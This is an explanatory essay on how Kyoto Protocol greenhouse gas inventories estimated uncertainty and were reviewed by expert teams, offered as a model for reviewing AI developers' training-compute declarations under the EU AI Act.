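# Greenhouse gas inventory review and conservative adjustments as a model for AI compute declarations

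## What do greenhouse gas inventories and compute declarations have in common?

A greenhouse gas inventory is a country's yearly account, by category and by gas, of what its power stations, vehicles, factories, farms and landfills emit and what its forests and soils absorb. Inventories gained legal consequences under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty adopted in 1997 that took effect in 2005. Most industrialised countries accepted a limit on their emissions, and the inventories were used to judge whether they had stayed within it. Each country compiled its own inventory, and teams of government-nominated experts reviewed it every year. If the experts judged an estimate too low, they could, as a last resort, replace it with a deliberately cautious one.

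Legislators now attach duties to another self-reported number, the amount of computation used to train an AI model. The developer calculates it from records that few people outside the company see, and an authority has to decide whether to believe it. Reviewers of greenhouse gas inventories under the Kyoto Protocol were in much the same position in 2009.

### Training compute and what a threshold does

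A current AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model does well on its training data, and each round of adjustment takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of these arithmetic operations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and 10^25 FLOP is ten million billion billion operations. FLOP is an amount, and is easily confused with FLOP per second, the rate that measures a chip's speed.

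A threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's science service, gives several reasons to use compute, even though people worry about what a model can do. Compute correlates with capability, according to research on "scaling laws". A developer can estimate it before training starts, long before anyone could test the finished model. Outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, could in principle check it without seeing trade secrets. And because compute costs money, a high threshold mostly applies to firms that can afford the paperwork.

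Compute is only a rough proxy for capability, according to the same study. Better algorithms let each generation of models do more with less compute. Developers also get more and more of their gains from computation that a model performs while answering a question, which weakens the link between the compute used in the main training run and what the model can do. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend using a threshold to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models for scrutiny, and they advise against using it to measure any particular capability. If thresholds are used this way, an error in a declared figure matters mainly when it puts a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

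### Who declares compute today

A compute declaration is a statement by a developer or a state of how much training compute a model used or will use. The clearest legal duty to make one is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model belongs to the category of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Providers of models in this category must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

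Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate a model's compute before the large pre-training run begins, since they have to plan and reserve the chips by then anyway. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks at most. The notification gives the amount in FLOP to two significant figures (the Commission's example is 2.3 × 10^25) and explains how the provider estimated it. The guidelines also set a permitted margin of error for the estimate. A provider can argue in the same notification that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the burden of proof is on the provider, and the duties apply in the meantime.

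For any comparison with climate treaties, it matters that a provider whose estimate comes out below 10^25 files no notification. Under the guidelines, it is only expected to keep monitoring its compute use in case the total rises. So when an estimate is too low, the regulator normally receives no declaration to question. However, the Act requires most providers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and hand over that information on request. If a provider should have notified and did not, the Commission can itself classify the model and impose a fine.

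These duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for general-purpose AI models, has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The amendments to the Act that came into force in July 2026 gave companies more time on other matters but, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes, did not change the duties on general-purpose models. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, they concerned security, outside evaluation, monitoring after release, copyright and summaries of training content. No dispute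 over a compute figure seems to have come up yet.

The nearest counterpart in force in the United States is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a state law that took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to report how much compute they used. The federal government asked for reports on training runs above the same threshold under an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

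There appears to be no treaty that limits training compute, and no public sign by late November 2026 that governments are negotiating one. On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General was still asking states to begin discussions on managing AI risk, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The understanding between the American and Chinese presidents, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, is about human involvement in military decisions.

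### What Kyoto asked countries to count

The Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, set binding numerical targets for some three dozen of its Parties (the states bound by it), all industrialised countries. Each target had a base year and a commitment period. A Party measured its reductions against the base year, which was 1990 in most cases. Its emissions counted against the target during the commitment period, which ran from 2008 to 2012 at first, then from 2013 to 2020 for a smaller group.

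A country's target was a percentage of its base-year emissions, and its budget was that amount multiplied by the number of years in the period. For example, a country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and accepted a target of 92 per cent would have had a budget of 460 million tonnes for 2008 to 2012 (92 million times five), which it could spread over the five years as it liked. The tonnes are of "carbon dioxide equivalent", a unit that converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with a comparable warming effect. A country that exceeded its budget could buy allowances from one that had emitted less than its own. A country therefore did not have to cut or pay for any emissions missing from its inventory.

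In the base year, by contrast, countries had an incentive to overstate their emissions. Suppose the imaginary country had emitted 98 million tonnes in 1990 but reported 100 million. The extra 2 million tonnes would have increased its budget by 9.2 million (2 × 0.92 × 5) without any real cut in emissions. Reviewers of Kyoto inventories therefore had to watch for figures that were too low in the commitment period and too high in the base year.

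Nobody can yet fully measure a whole country's emissions directly, because there are too many sources. A large power station can have a monitor in its chimney, but there is no equivalent for a national herd of cattle or several million cars and boilers. Measuring the air instead is also difficult, because gases drift across borders within days and because plants and oceans exchange far more carbon dioxide with the atmosphere than people add to it. Scientists can combine air readings with weather models to estimate where a gas came from. These estimates are a useful cross-check on an inventory, but for one country in one year they are usually too uncertain to hold a government to.

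What a country does know is how much fuel it burned, since somebody metered that fuel, sold it and taxed it. So inventories use an indirect route:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data are the measured quantity of an emitting activity, such as tonnes of fuel burned. The emission factor is the emissions per unit of that activity. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, publishes methods and default factors for countries that lack their own. Its 2006 guidelines give diesel an energy content of 43 terajoules per thousand tonnes and an emission factor of 74.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule. Burning a million tonnes of diesel therefore emits about 3.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

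Multiplying the amount of an activity by an emission factor works very well for fuels, because nearly all the carbon in diesel ends up as carbon dioxide whoever burns it. It works much less well for farms. A government may know to the tonne how much nitrogen fertiliser its farmers bought and still have only a rough estimate of the emissions, because the share of nitrogen that escapes from the soil as nitrous oxide depends on rain, temperature and the soil itself. The 2006 default for that share is 1 per cent, with a range from 0.3 to 3 per cent.

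### The same multiplication

Developers do not usually count the operations of a training run one by one either. The European Commission describes two ways to estimate them. The first starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the chip's theoretical maximum. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves, and it is always well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. With utilisation at 50 per cent, the Commission gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The chip-hours come from the developer's published description of the model, but the 50 per cent is an assumption. At 35 per cent, the total would be about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

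The second way is to estimate training compute from the model's parameters and its training tokens, which are the fragments of text it trains on. For a common type of language model, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train.

Both formulas fit the inventory pattern. In the first, chips multiplied by time gives the activity, in chip-hours, and peak speed multiplied by utilisation gives the operations per chip-hour. In the second, the activity is the number of tokens, and six times the number of parameters gives the operations per token. Neither the IPCC nor the Commission draws this analogy, but it helps show where uncertainty is likely. Chip-hours resemble fuel sales because a supplier may have invoices for them. Utilisation is more like the fertiliser factor. It varies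 from run to run, and the best evidence for it is in the developer's logs.

Governments compile their own inventories, and developers likewise estimate their own compute. Erben and colleagues found that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was the only company building reasoning-specialised models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute allocation, and they had to piece together much of their guidance from limited data and informal conversations with employees. Both governments and developers usually gain from a low figure. Under Kyoto every tonne left out of an inventory had some value, whereas developers have reason to understate their compute only when it is near the threshold. A company whose model is at five times the threshold gains nothing by cutting 10 per cent from its estimate.

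Near the 10^25 FLOP threshold, though, the incentive to report a low figure is strong. A 30-day run on 10,000 of the same chips at 40 per cent utilisation totals 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, so the provider must notify the Commission. At 38 per cent, the total falls to 9.7 × 10^24 and no notification is required. The provider could reach the lower figure without lying, by choosing the most favourable of several defensible averages for utilisation.

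Suppose a reviewer asks about the 38 per cent, and the developer cannot or will not produce the records behind it. The reviewer could accept the figure, keep asking, or treat the gap itself as a breach. Kyoto's negotiators gave review teams another option, which was to calculate their own figure and multiply it by a factor from a fixed table, so that any remaining error would probably count against the country that had reported badly. The Commission's instructions for estimating compute are written for providers and include no such table. This raises the question of whether a reviewer may replace a doubtful declared figure with a cautious one.

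## How does an inventory state and rank its uncertainties?

Before reviewers replace a doubtful figure, they need to know roughly how wrong it could be, and the IPCC's guidelines ask the country itself to estimate this. For each category, the inventory's compilers give a range around their estimate that should have a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value. If they report 100 units ±30 per cent, the true figure is very likely between 70 and 130. The range can extend further above the estimate than below it, because emissions from a source cannot be less than zero but can be several times the estimate. A poorly known source might therefore have a range from −50 to +100 per cent.

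*Uncertainties* (Frey, Penman and colleagues, 2006), a chapter of the IPCC's 2006 guidelines, distinguishes random error from bias. Random error scatters estimates on both sides of the true value and shrinks with more measurements, whereas bias pushes every estimate in the same direction however many measurements there are. Compilers are supposed to deal with bias before they work out the uncertainty range. If they know that their timber harvest statistics are 5 per cent too low, for example, they should first raise the estimate by 5 per cent. The published range therefore covers mostly random error.

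### Three tiers of method

The width of the uncertainty range depends a lot on how the country made its estimate. The IPCC sorts estimation methods into three tiers. In Tier 1, a country multiplies its activity data by default emission factors from the guidelines. In Tier 2, it replaces the defaults with factors based on measurements from its own territory. In Tier 3, it uses detailed models or direct measurement.

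American compilers have used all three tiers for the same category, the carbon that soils under long-established cropland gain or lose each year. *Uncertainties* (Paciornik, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2019), an update of the 2006 chapter, compares the results.

At Tier 1, the compilers sorted the land by climate, soil and management and applied the IPCC's default factors to each class. The result had an uncertainty range of ±59 per cent. The defaults come from fields all over the world, and much of the variation among those fields is irrelevant to any one country.

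For Tier 2, the compilers kept the same land data and derived new factors from 46 field experiments on ploughing, 19 on carbon going into the soil, and 35 on the change between natural vegetation and long-term cultivation. The new factors narrowed the range to ±40 per cent. The factors were the right thing to work on because the land data were already good. An earlier Tier 2 analysis that Frey and colleagues describe used land records from more than 400,000 locations and traced 90 per cent of the remaining uncertainty to the factors.

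For Tier 3, the compilers used a computer model that simulates how water moves through soil, crops grow and plant matter decays. They compared its predictions with independent measurements to correct for biases and judge how precise the results were. With this method, the range narrowed to ±16 per cent.

Frey and colleagues warn that moving to a higher tier can widen the stated uncertainty range, because a more detailed method may reveal complications that the simple one ignored. In that case the old range was too narrow, and the country knows no less than it did before.

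Tier 2 and Tier 3 also need a lot more data, so the IPCC expects countries to use them mainly for key categories, the ones that matter most to the national total, its trend or its uncertainty. Goodwin, Paciornik and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Choice and Identification of Key Categories*, allow a country that lacks the resources to stay at Tier 1 for a key category if it documents the reason. The country should then put that category at the top of its list for improvement.

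### Combining the errors

To get from individual inputs to a range for the national total, compilers have to combine many errors. The IPCC calls its simpler method Approach 1, and it consists of two formulas. In both of them, U is half the width of the 95 per cent range, as a percentage of the estimate. When compilers multiply quantities, such as activity data and an emission factor, they combine the percentages:

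U(product) = √(U₁² + U₂² + … + Uₙ²)

When they add quantities x₁, x₂ and so on, such as the emissions of different categories, they first convert each percentage into tonnes:

U(sum) = √((U₁x₁)² + (U₂x₂)² + … + (Uₙxₙ)²) ÷ (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

Because the errors are squared before they are added, the largest one dominates. Road diesel in Finland's inventory for 2016, which Paciornik and colleagues reproduce, is an example. The Finnish compilers put the uncertainty at 1 per cent for the amount of fuel and 1.5 per cent for the carbon dioxide emission factor, so the uncertainty of the carbon dioxide emissions is √(1² + 1.5²), or 1.8 per cent. The diesel also produces a little nitrous oxide, and the emission factor for that is uncertain by 140 per cent. The combined uncertainty of the nitrous oxide emissions is still 140 per cent, so better fuel statistics would barely reduce it.

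The table applies the sum formula to an invented country with three categories and total emissions of 1,000 units. Its last column gives each category's share of the sum of squares under the square root.

| Category | Emissions | Uncertainty | In units | Share of emissions | Share of squared uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from energy | 800 | ±5% | ±40 | 80% | 11% |
| Nitrous oxide from soils | 100 | ±100% | ±100 | 10% | 71% |
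| Methane from waste | 100 | ±50% | ±50 | 10% | 18% |

The combined uncertainty is √(40² + 100² + 50²), or about 119 units, so the national total is 1,000 units ±12 per cent. Adding the three errors would give 190 units, or 19 per cent, which overstates the uncertainty because independent errors rarely all reach their extremes in the same direction.

Energy is the largest category but contributes the least to the total uncertainty. If the country spent its budget on halving the error in energy, the uncertainty of its total would fall from ±11.9 to ±11.4 per cent. Halving the error in soils instead would reduce it to ±8.1 per cent.

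### When the formulas fail

Approach 1 works best if the errors are small, symmetrical and independent. Frey and colleagues put the limit at a standard deviation of about 30 per cent of the average, or a 95 per cent range of roughly ±60 per cent. Beyond that, the product formula tends to understate the uncertainty. The soils in the invented country are well past the limit, and their ±100 per cent, taken literally, means that they might emit nothing. Frey and colleagues give an example in which the range is really −65 to +126 per cent but Approach 1 would give ±100 per cent. With the asymmetrical range, the soils would emit between 35 and 226 units.

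Correlated errors are another problem. Suppose that whenever the estimate for soils was too low, the estimate for waste was too low to the same degree. The two errors would add up to ±150 units instead of partly cancelling, and the uncertainty of the national total would rise from 12 to 15.5 per cent.

Paciornik and colleagues estimate the methane from the manure of 350,000 dairy cows, which is left on pasture, stored as liquid slurry or stored as solids. Approach 1 gives an uncertainty of ±41.5 per cent for each of the three estimates and ±35.2 per cent for their sum. But all three use the same herd size, animal weight and excretion rate, so an error in any of these shifts all three at once. A simulation of the sum gives ±36.4 to ±37.2 per cent, depending on how it models the division of manure among the three systems. Counting the shared errors only once brings the Approach 1 result to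 about ±37 per cent, so the shared inputs seem to explain most of the difference.

The gap is small here because slurry accounts for most of the methane. Approach 1 can treat two errors only as fully independent or fully correlated, so the IPCC recommends Approach 2 for errors that are partly correlated.

Approach 2 uses Monte Carlo simulation. For every input, compilers choose a probability distribution, which describes how likely each possible value is, and they specify which inputs vary together. A computer then draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates emissions in the usual way and stores the result. It repeats this thousands of times, until the average and spread of the results barely change. The uncertainty is the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

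Monte Carlo simulation can handle distributions of any shape or width, and partial correlations, but it cannot improve the inputs. If a compiler gives an emission factor too narrow a distribution, 50,000 repetitions will produce a smooth curve that is also too narrow.

### Which categories are key

Compilers can identify key categories in several ways, and the invented country shows why they need more than one. In the simplest, by level, they rank the categories from largest to smallest and count them as key until together they make up 95 per cent of the total. Categories that absorb carbon, such as forests, count by their absolute size. In the invented country, energy and soils reach only 90 per cent, so waste is key as well. A real inventory has far more categories, and many small ones fall outside the 95 per cent.

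Ranking by trend picks out categories whose emissions have changed a lot since the base year, even if they are now small. Suppose the country's base-year emissions were 900 units from energy, 100 from soils and 150 from waste. Energy emissions have since fallen by 100 units and waste emissions by 50, so both categories are key by trend. Soils are not, because their emissions have not changed.

When compilers also consider the uncertainties, the order becomes soils, waste and energy, as in the table's column of units. A government that looked only at the trend would have no reason to improve its estimate for soils, even though soils account for most of the uncertainty in its total.

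Goodwin and colleagues add several criteria that need no calculation. Compilers should treat a category as key if they expect it to grow substantially, or if the government has applied measures to reduce its emissions, because people will want to know whether the measures worked. They should also do so if they suspect a category is very uncertain but have not yet quantified its uncertainty.

### What national inventories report

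The United Kingdom's inventory for 2003 had an uncertainty of about ±17 per cent under Approach 1. Monte Carlo simulation gave a lopsided range, from 6 per cent below the average to 17 per cent above it. Frey and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the inventory combines large, fairly well-known fossil fuel emissions with very uncertain nitrous oxide emissions from soils.

The UK knew its trend much better than its total. Emissions had fallen by 13 per cent since 1990, and the simulation gave a range of 11 to 16 per cent. A country often uses the same emission factor for both years, so an error in the factor affects both totals and partly cancels in the comparison. Suppose that soils in the invented country really emitted 200 units in both years instead of 100. The reported current total would be about 9 per cent too low, but the fall since the base year would change only from 13 to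 12 per cent. Kyoto targets benefited from this because they were percentages of base-year emissions. A compute threshold has no base year, so an error in a declared figure does not cancel in this way.

Uncertainties can be much larger, as in Finland's inventory for 2016. Its net total, after subtracting what forests and soils absorbed, was 31.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, ±44 per cent. The total had fallen by 45 per cent since the base year, with an uncertainty of ±34 percentage points, so the true fall could have been anywhere from about 10 to 79 per cent.

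Fuel contributed very little of this uncertainty. Finland's energy industries emitted 9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from coal and other solid fuels, more than a quarter of the net total, but these emissions contributed about 0.01 per cent of the total squared uncertainty. Frey and colleagues had already identified changes in the carbon stored in land and forests as the main source of uncertainty in the Finnish inventory for 2003, when the total was uncertain by about ±16 per cent. Paciornik and colleagues warn that percentage uncertainties can become very large, and mean little, in a country where emissions and removals nearly cancel out, because the uncertainty is divided by a small net total.

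The categories with the widest uncertainty ranges are often too small to matter to the total. In Finland, nitrous oxide emissions from petrol cars were uncertain by ±150 per cent, but they amounted to less than 14,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, out of a national total of tens of millions.

### Why uncertainty is not a compliance test

Frey and colleagues write that uncertainty analysis is "first and foremost" a way to decide where a country should improve its inventory. Training slides from the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC), *Uncertainty analysis in GHG inventories* (2025), give the same purpose almost two decades later. The IPCC sets no level of precision that an inventory must reach.

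One reason is that the uncertainty of a national total depends on what the country emits. Paciornik and colleagues note that some countries have a larger share of emissions from categories that are hard to measure. A country with many farms and forests can prepare its inventory with great care and still report a wider uncertainty range than a country that mostly burns coal and does the minimum. A limit on uncertainty would penalise the first country for its mix of emissions.

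Such a limit would also discourage better methods, since moving to a higher tier sometimes widens the stated range. If a wide range had legal consequences, compilers would have a reason to state a narrow one, and few people could contradict them.

An uncertainty range would often not have shown whether a country had met its target. If the UK's target had been a 12 per cent cut in emissions, its estimated range of 11 to 16 per cent would have been consistent with both meeting the target and missing it. Kyoto's accounting therefore compared central estimates and ignored the ranges around them. The one exception was in adjustments, where reviewers used stricter conservativeness factors for more uncertain categories.

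### What the ranges leave out

Many inventory uncertainties are opinions, which is the usual criticism of them, and the IPCC has long accepted this. Under its 1996 guidelines, countries calculate a range statistically if they have enough data and otherwise let national experts judge it. The 2006 chapter tries to make this more disciplined. An interviewer asks the expert for a high value that the true figure has only a 1 in 40 chance of exceeding, has the expert explain the reasoning, and then does the same for the low end. The interviewer also tests for overconfidence by asking about values outside the range.

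Even so, judgements can differ widely. Paciornik and colleagues use Italy's estimate of methane belched by livestock as their model example of a Monte Carlo analysis. The most influential input in that analysis is the number of dairy cows. The national statistics institute put the uncertainty of livestock numbers at 5 to 6 per cent, while experts at ISPRA, the agency that compiles the inventory, assumed 10 per cent. The simulation used a standard deviation of 20 per cent for the number of dairy cows, or a 95 per cent range of about ±39 per cent. The Approach 1 calculation for the same category used ±3 per cent for its activity data.

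The results were ±20.2 per cent under Approach 1 and −21.8 to +31.7 per cent by simulation. The two calculations also assumed very different uncertainties for the number of cows in Italy, so the whole difference can't be credited to simulation being the better method.

For this reason, the written explanation behind a range may be more useful than the range itself. The GHG Institute, which trains inventory compilers, teaches that later improvements come from detailed descriptions of the problems in the data. A reviewer can check a statement that a survey missed small farms much more easily than an unexplained ±10 per cent.

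A more serious weakness is that the ranges cover only the errors that compilers know about. Frey and colleagues list eight causes of uncertainty, including missing sources, unrepresentative data and misreporting, and say that these three typically lead to bias. But both approaches assume that compilers have already removed the bias they know of, and treat any remaining error as random. Frey and colleagues acknowledge that unknown bias may remain.

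Suppose the invented country has gas pipelines that leak methane equivalent to 150 units of carbon dioxide a year, and nobody has recorded the leaks. They add nothing to the reported emissions or the reported uncertainty. The inventory still reports 1,000 ±12 per cent, with an upper limit of 1,119 units, while the country emits 1,150. More careful statistics on energy, soils and waste would make the problem worse by narrowing the range around the wrong total.

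Measurements of the air, made independently of the inventory, can sometimes reveal a gap like this. Goodwin and colleagues suggest a simpler method for compilers, which is to check the inventory of a country in similar circumstances for categories missing from their own.

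## Who reviews an inventory, and under what rules?

Compilers seldom find a missing source by refining the estimates they already have, so it helps if an outsider reads the inventory. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a temporary group of specialists from other countries, called an expert review team (ERT), checked a Party's yearly submission, questioned the government about it and wrote a report, which the UN climate secretariat published. Most of the rules are in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2006), which contains the decisions Kyoto's Parties made at their first meeting, in Montreal in late 2005.

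### From roster to team

Governments nominated experts to a roster, and the secretariat picked each team from it. International organisations could also nominate people, but the secretariat was to use them only when no government nominee had the right expertise. Each team had to be able to review every sector of the inventory, from energy to waste, and the registry that recorded the country's emission allowances. The rules set no fixed team size.

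In choosing a review team, the secretariat had to put skills first, then aim for a balance between industrialised and developing countries, with a spread of regions within each group. If possible, at least one member was to be fluent in the language of the country under review. Funds from the climate process paid for experts from developing countries and the former communist economies, while other industrialised countries paid for their own.

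Nobody could review their own country, or a country that had nominated or funded them. Reviewers served in a personal capacity and had to refrain from political judgement. Lead reviewers needed long experience of compiling inventories or managing the institutions that do so, and people with that experience mostly work for the agencies that other teams review. They were therefore checking the work of their peers, and knew where a colleague might have taken shortcuts. They also knew that a foreign team would soon review their own country's inventory, which could have made some of them lenient. To limit familiarity, the rules prevented an identical team or the same lead reviewers from reviewing a country two years running.

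Two lead reviewers ran each team, one from an industrialised country and one from a developing country. They wrote the work plan, coordinated the questions to the government and kept the team focused on the priority categories. They also had to ensure that similar gaps in different countries' inventories got the same treatment. An expert needed experience of at least two reviews, one of them an in-country review, to become a lead reviewer. Terms lasted two or three years so that some experience carried over from one round to the next.

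### Courses and examinations

Experts needed more than a place on the roster to review. The Montreal decisions added three courses to the basic training that reviewers took under the UN climate convention, Kyoto's parent treaty. The courses covered national systems (the institutions and procedures a country uses to compile its inventory), adjustments, and the accounting of emission budgets. The secretariat was to offer the adjustments course to 50 experienced reviewers a year and to the lead reviewers. Anyone who might have to apply an adjustment had to pass the examination. Experts could skip the lessons if they passed a similar test.

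The programme for Kyoto's second commitment period, in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2016), kept these subjects and added courses on registries and land use. All five examinations were online. New inventory reviewers and new lead reviewers had to pass the examinations on national systems and adjustments before they joined a team, but experienced reviewers did not. Every land-use reviewer, however experienced, had to pass the land-use examination, probably because the accounting rules for forests had changed.

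An expert who failed the examination could retake it once if he or she had completed all the coursework on time and the retake cost the secretariat nothing extra. A newcomer who failed twice therefore could not join the teams that required the examination. The secretariat invited newcomers who passed to take part in a review alongside experienced colleagues.

Neither training programme had guaranteed funding. Both decisions made the courses depend on available money and encouraged richer Parties to contribute.

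### Desk, centralised and in-country reviews

In a desk review, the experts worked from their home countries. In a centralised review, they met for about a week, normally at the secretariat's offices in Bonn, and reviewed several countries' inventories together. In an in-country review, they travelled to the country and met with the people who had compiled the figures.

Reviewers normally did the yearly review as a desk or centralised review, and they also visited each Party at least once during the commitment period. They made a separate, earlier visit as part of the initial review that settled the country's emission budget. They checked the base-year inventory only once before the commitment period, so this earlier visit was their main opportunity to catch an inflated base year. The Parties ruled out desk reviews for the last inventory of the period, on which the final accounts depended.

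Reviewers needed the government's consent for any visit. If a team found an issue in the papers that it thought it could resolve only in person, it could ask for an extra visit, but it had to give its reasons and send a list of questions in advance.

Each annual review began with an initial check, done partly by computer, of whether the submission had arrived on time, in the right format and with every category filled in. A country could enter "NE", for "not estimated", but reviewers looked at whether it did so often. They also looked for any missing category that had once made up 7 per cent or more of the country's emissions. In the detailed review that followed, reviewers compared the figures with earlier submissions and, where they could, with outside statistics. They also checked the choice of methods and emission factors, and whether the country had fixed the problems identified in earlier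 reports. The whole process was to take no more than a year from the inventory's due date.

### What a team could ask and conclude

Teams could ask as many questions as they liked. According to UNFCCC's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2004), lead reviewers meeting that year decided against a limit but wanted teams to concentrate on the most important categories. Governments had to make "every reasonable effort" to answer.

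The team had to test the submission against the agreed guidelines. The UNFCCC rules sorted problems into five kinds: transparency, consistency over time, comparability with other countries, completeness and accuracy. Even accuracy was largely procedural. An accuracy problem meant a failure to follow agreed methods, for example by not estimating uncertainty or not dealing with it as the IPCC recommends. The team did not have to establish what the country had really emitted.

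A review team could therefore accept a wrong estimate. If the guidelines allowed a country to use the IPCC's default factor for nitrous oxide from fertiliser, and the country applied it correctly, the team had no grounds to object, even though the factor is so uncertain that the country might be reporting only a third of its real emissions from that source. The team could also object to a correct estimate if the country had not documented where it came from.

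The IPCC's guidelines include gas leaks, so if the invented country had left the entry for its leaking pipelines blank, the initial check would have caught it. If the government had reported some leaks but forgotten half the network, the review team might have noticed that the length of pipeline did not match other statistics and asked why. But nothing in the rules let reviewers walk along a pipeline with a gas detector, or question the operator without the government's agreement.

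The lead reviewers' guidance from 2004 told teams not to treat a mismatch between national data and outside statistics, such as the International Energy Agency's, as proof of an error. They were to ask the government about it first. If they found the national data reliable and well documented, they were to leave the mismatch out of the report. If the government could not explain a large mismatch, the team could "encourage" it to find the reason.

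This caution was justified. Reviewers often divided a country's reported emissions by its activity data and compared the result, the implied emission factor, with other countries' factors. An unusual value could come from an error or from a difference in bookkeeping. Some countries measure the energy in fuel by its gross calorific value, which includes the heat that water vapour carries away in the exhaust, while others use the net value, which excludes it. For natural gas, the net value is about 10 per cent lower. The IPCC's default for gas is 56.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule on the net basis, so a country that burned the same gas but used the gross basis would show a factor of about 50.5. A reviewer who didn't know this might accuse the country of leaving out a tenth of its emissions. The lead reviewers admitted that some teams had misused such comparisons.

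If a Party did not provide the data that a team needed to judge an estimate, the team had to assume that the Party had not followed the guidelines. The burden of proof was on the Party, and missing data could lead to an adjustment. The timetable first gave the Party several chances to correct the problem. If a breach of a mandatory rule remained after that, the team listed it in its report as a "question of implementation", which went to the Kyoto Protocol's Compliance Committee. Teams could also note breaches of non-mandatory rules, but these had no legal consequences.

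### Confidential data

Detailed inventories can reveal business secrets. If a country has only one aluminium smelter, the national figure for aluminium production is also that smelter's output. Governments could therefore designate such data as confidential and publish only a larger total that included them. AI developers would probably ask for similar protection for their training logs.

The Party decided what was confidential. The UNFCCC's *Code of Practice for the Treatment of Confidential Information*, which governments adopted in 2003, required an official to sign a confidentiality claim and document its basis, such as a national law. The code gave neither the secretariat nor the reviewers a way to overrule the claim.

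Reviewers could still see confidential data, but only under close supervision. The Party delivered the data on paper, separately from the rest of the inventory. Under the UNFCCC procedures for applying the code, secretariat staff kept the papers in a locked filing cabinet, recorded who took them out and never entered them in the emissions database. Only reviewers who needed the data had access, usually the lead reviewers and the reviewer for the sector concerned. They read the papers with a staff member present and could not copy them. In a centralised review, access ended with the review week. During a visit, the host government decided whether to show the data and supervised the reading itself. In a desk review, the secretariat sent no confidential data.

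Every reviewer signed an agreement for expert review services, which bound them to secrecy even after the review ended. Reviewers had to disclose conflicts of interest, and the secretariat excluded anyone with a known conflict over a country's data from that country's review. The review report could not contain confidential information, so readers sometimes had to trust a conclusion without seeing the figures behind it.

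A 2004 UNFCCC decision asked Parties to show confidential data to review teams on request during centralised and in-country reviews. Outside those reviews, a Party could decline without breaking any reporting rule, so a country undergoing a desk review could withhold its smelter's output for that year.

Withholding the data for several years was harder. The team had to record in its report what it had asked for and not seen, and the secretariat was to avoid further desk reviews of that country if it could afford the alternatives. The Montreal decisions also let a later team that saw the data recommend an adjustment for the earlier years. If reviewers could not see the smelter's figures for 2008 and 2009, and the 2010 figures then showed that the method gave too low an estimate, they could recommend adjusting all three years.

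UNFCCC's *Information sensitivity, classification and handling procedures* (2025) is a newer version of the code for the Paris Agreement. Encrypted systems have largely replaced filing cabinets, and reviewers can receive confidential data electronically even in a desk review. Governments still decide what is confidential. If someone asks for the data after 20 years, the secretariat must get the country's consent before releasing it. A reviewer who breaks the confidentiality agreement loses their place on the review and may not join future ones.

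### Capacity and consistency

A year before the Kyoto Protocol took effect, teams were already reviewing industrialised countries' inventories under the parent convention. Of the 29 experts who attended the 2004 lead reviewers' meeting in Wellington, New Zealand, 28 were to serve as lead reviewers that year. With two to a team, that made 14 pairs for about 40 inventories, so each pair had roughly three to review.

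According to the UNFCCC conclusions from Wellington, the lead reviewers found centralised and desk reviews especially difficult because each team had to review so many inventories at once. They asked for an extra day, if funding allowed, and at least one printed set of documents for each country. They also wanted governments to be available to answer questions during the review week, since a late answer could arrive after the team had gone home.

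Consistency between reviews had long been a concern, and a 2002 UNFCCC decision had already revised the review guidelines partly to improve it. In Wellington, the lead reviewers thought that teams had generally applied the common guidance on how to identify departures from the IPCC's methods, but they asked for more such guidance. They also left open how hard a team should search for problems and how much freedom it should have to treat a good inventory differently from a poor one. Two careful teams could disagree on either question and reach different results.

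The European Community's inventory posed another difficulty because it was compiled from the member states' inventories, so an error in the total might have come from any of them. The lead reviewers agreed to return to it at their next meeting.

All this is the reviewers' own account of their work, and it does not include a count of how often teams treated the same problem differently. The ordinary process could not easily have produced one, because Kyoto's rules assigned each submission to a single team. To measure consistency, the secretariat would have needed to give the same inventory to two teams that did not consult each other. In conclusions that appear in UNFCCC records, governments credited the reviews, the training and the lead reviewers' meetings with making the process more efficient and improving the quality of inventories. However, this was a diplomatic judgement by the same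 governments that nominated the reviewers and submitted the inventories.

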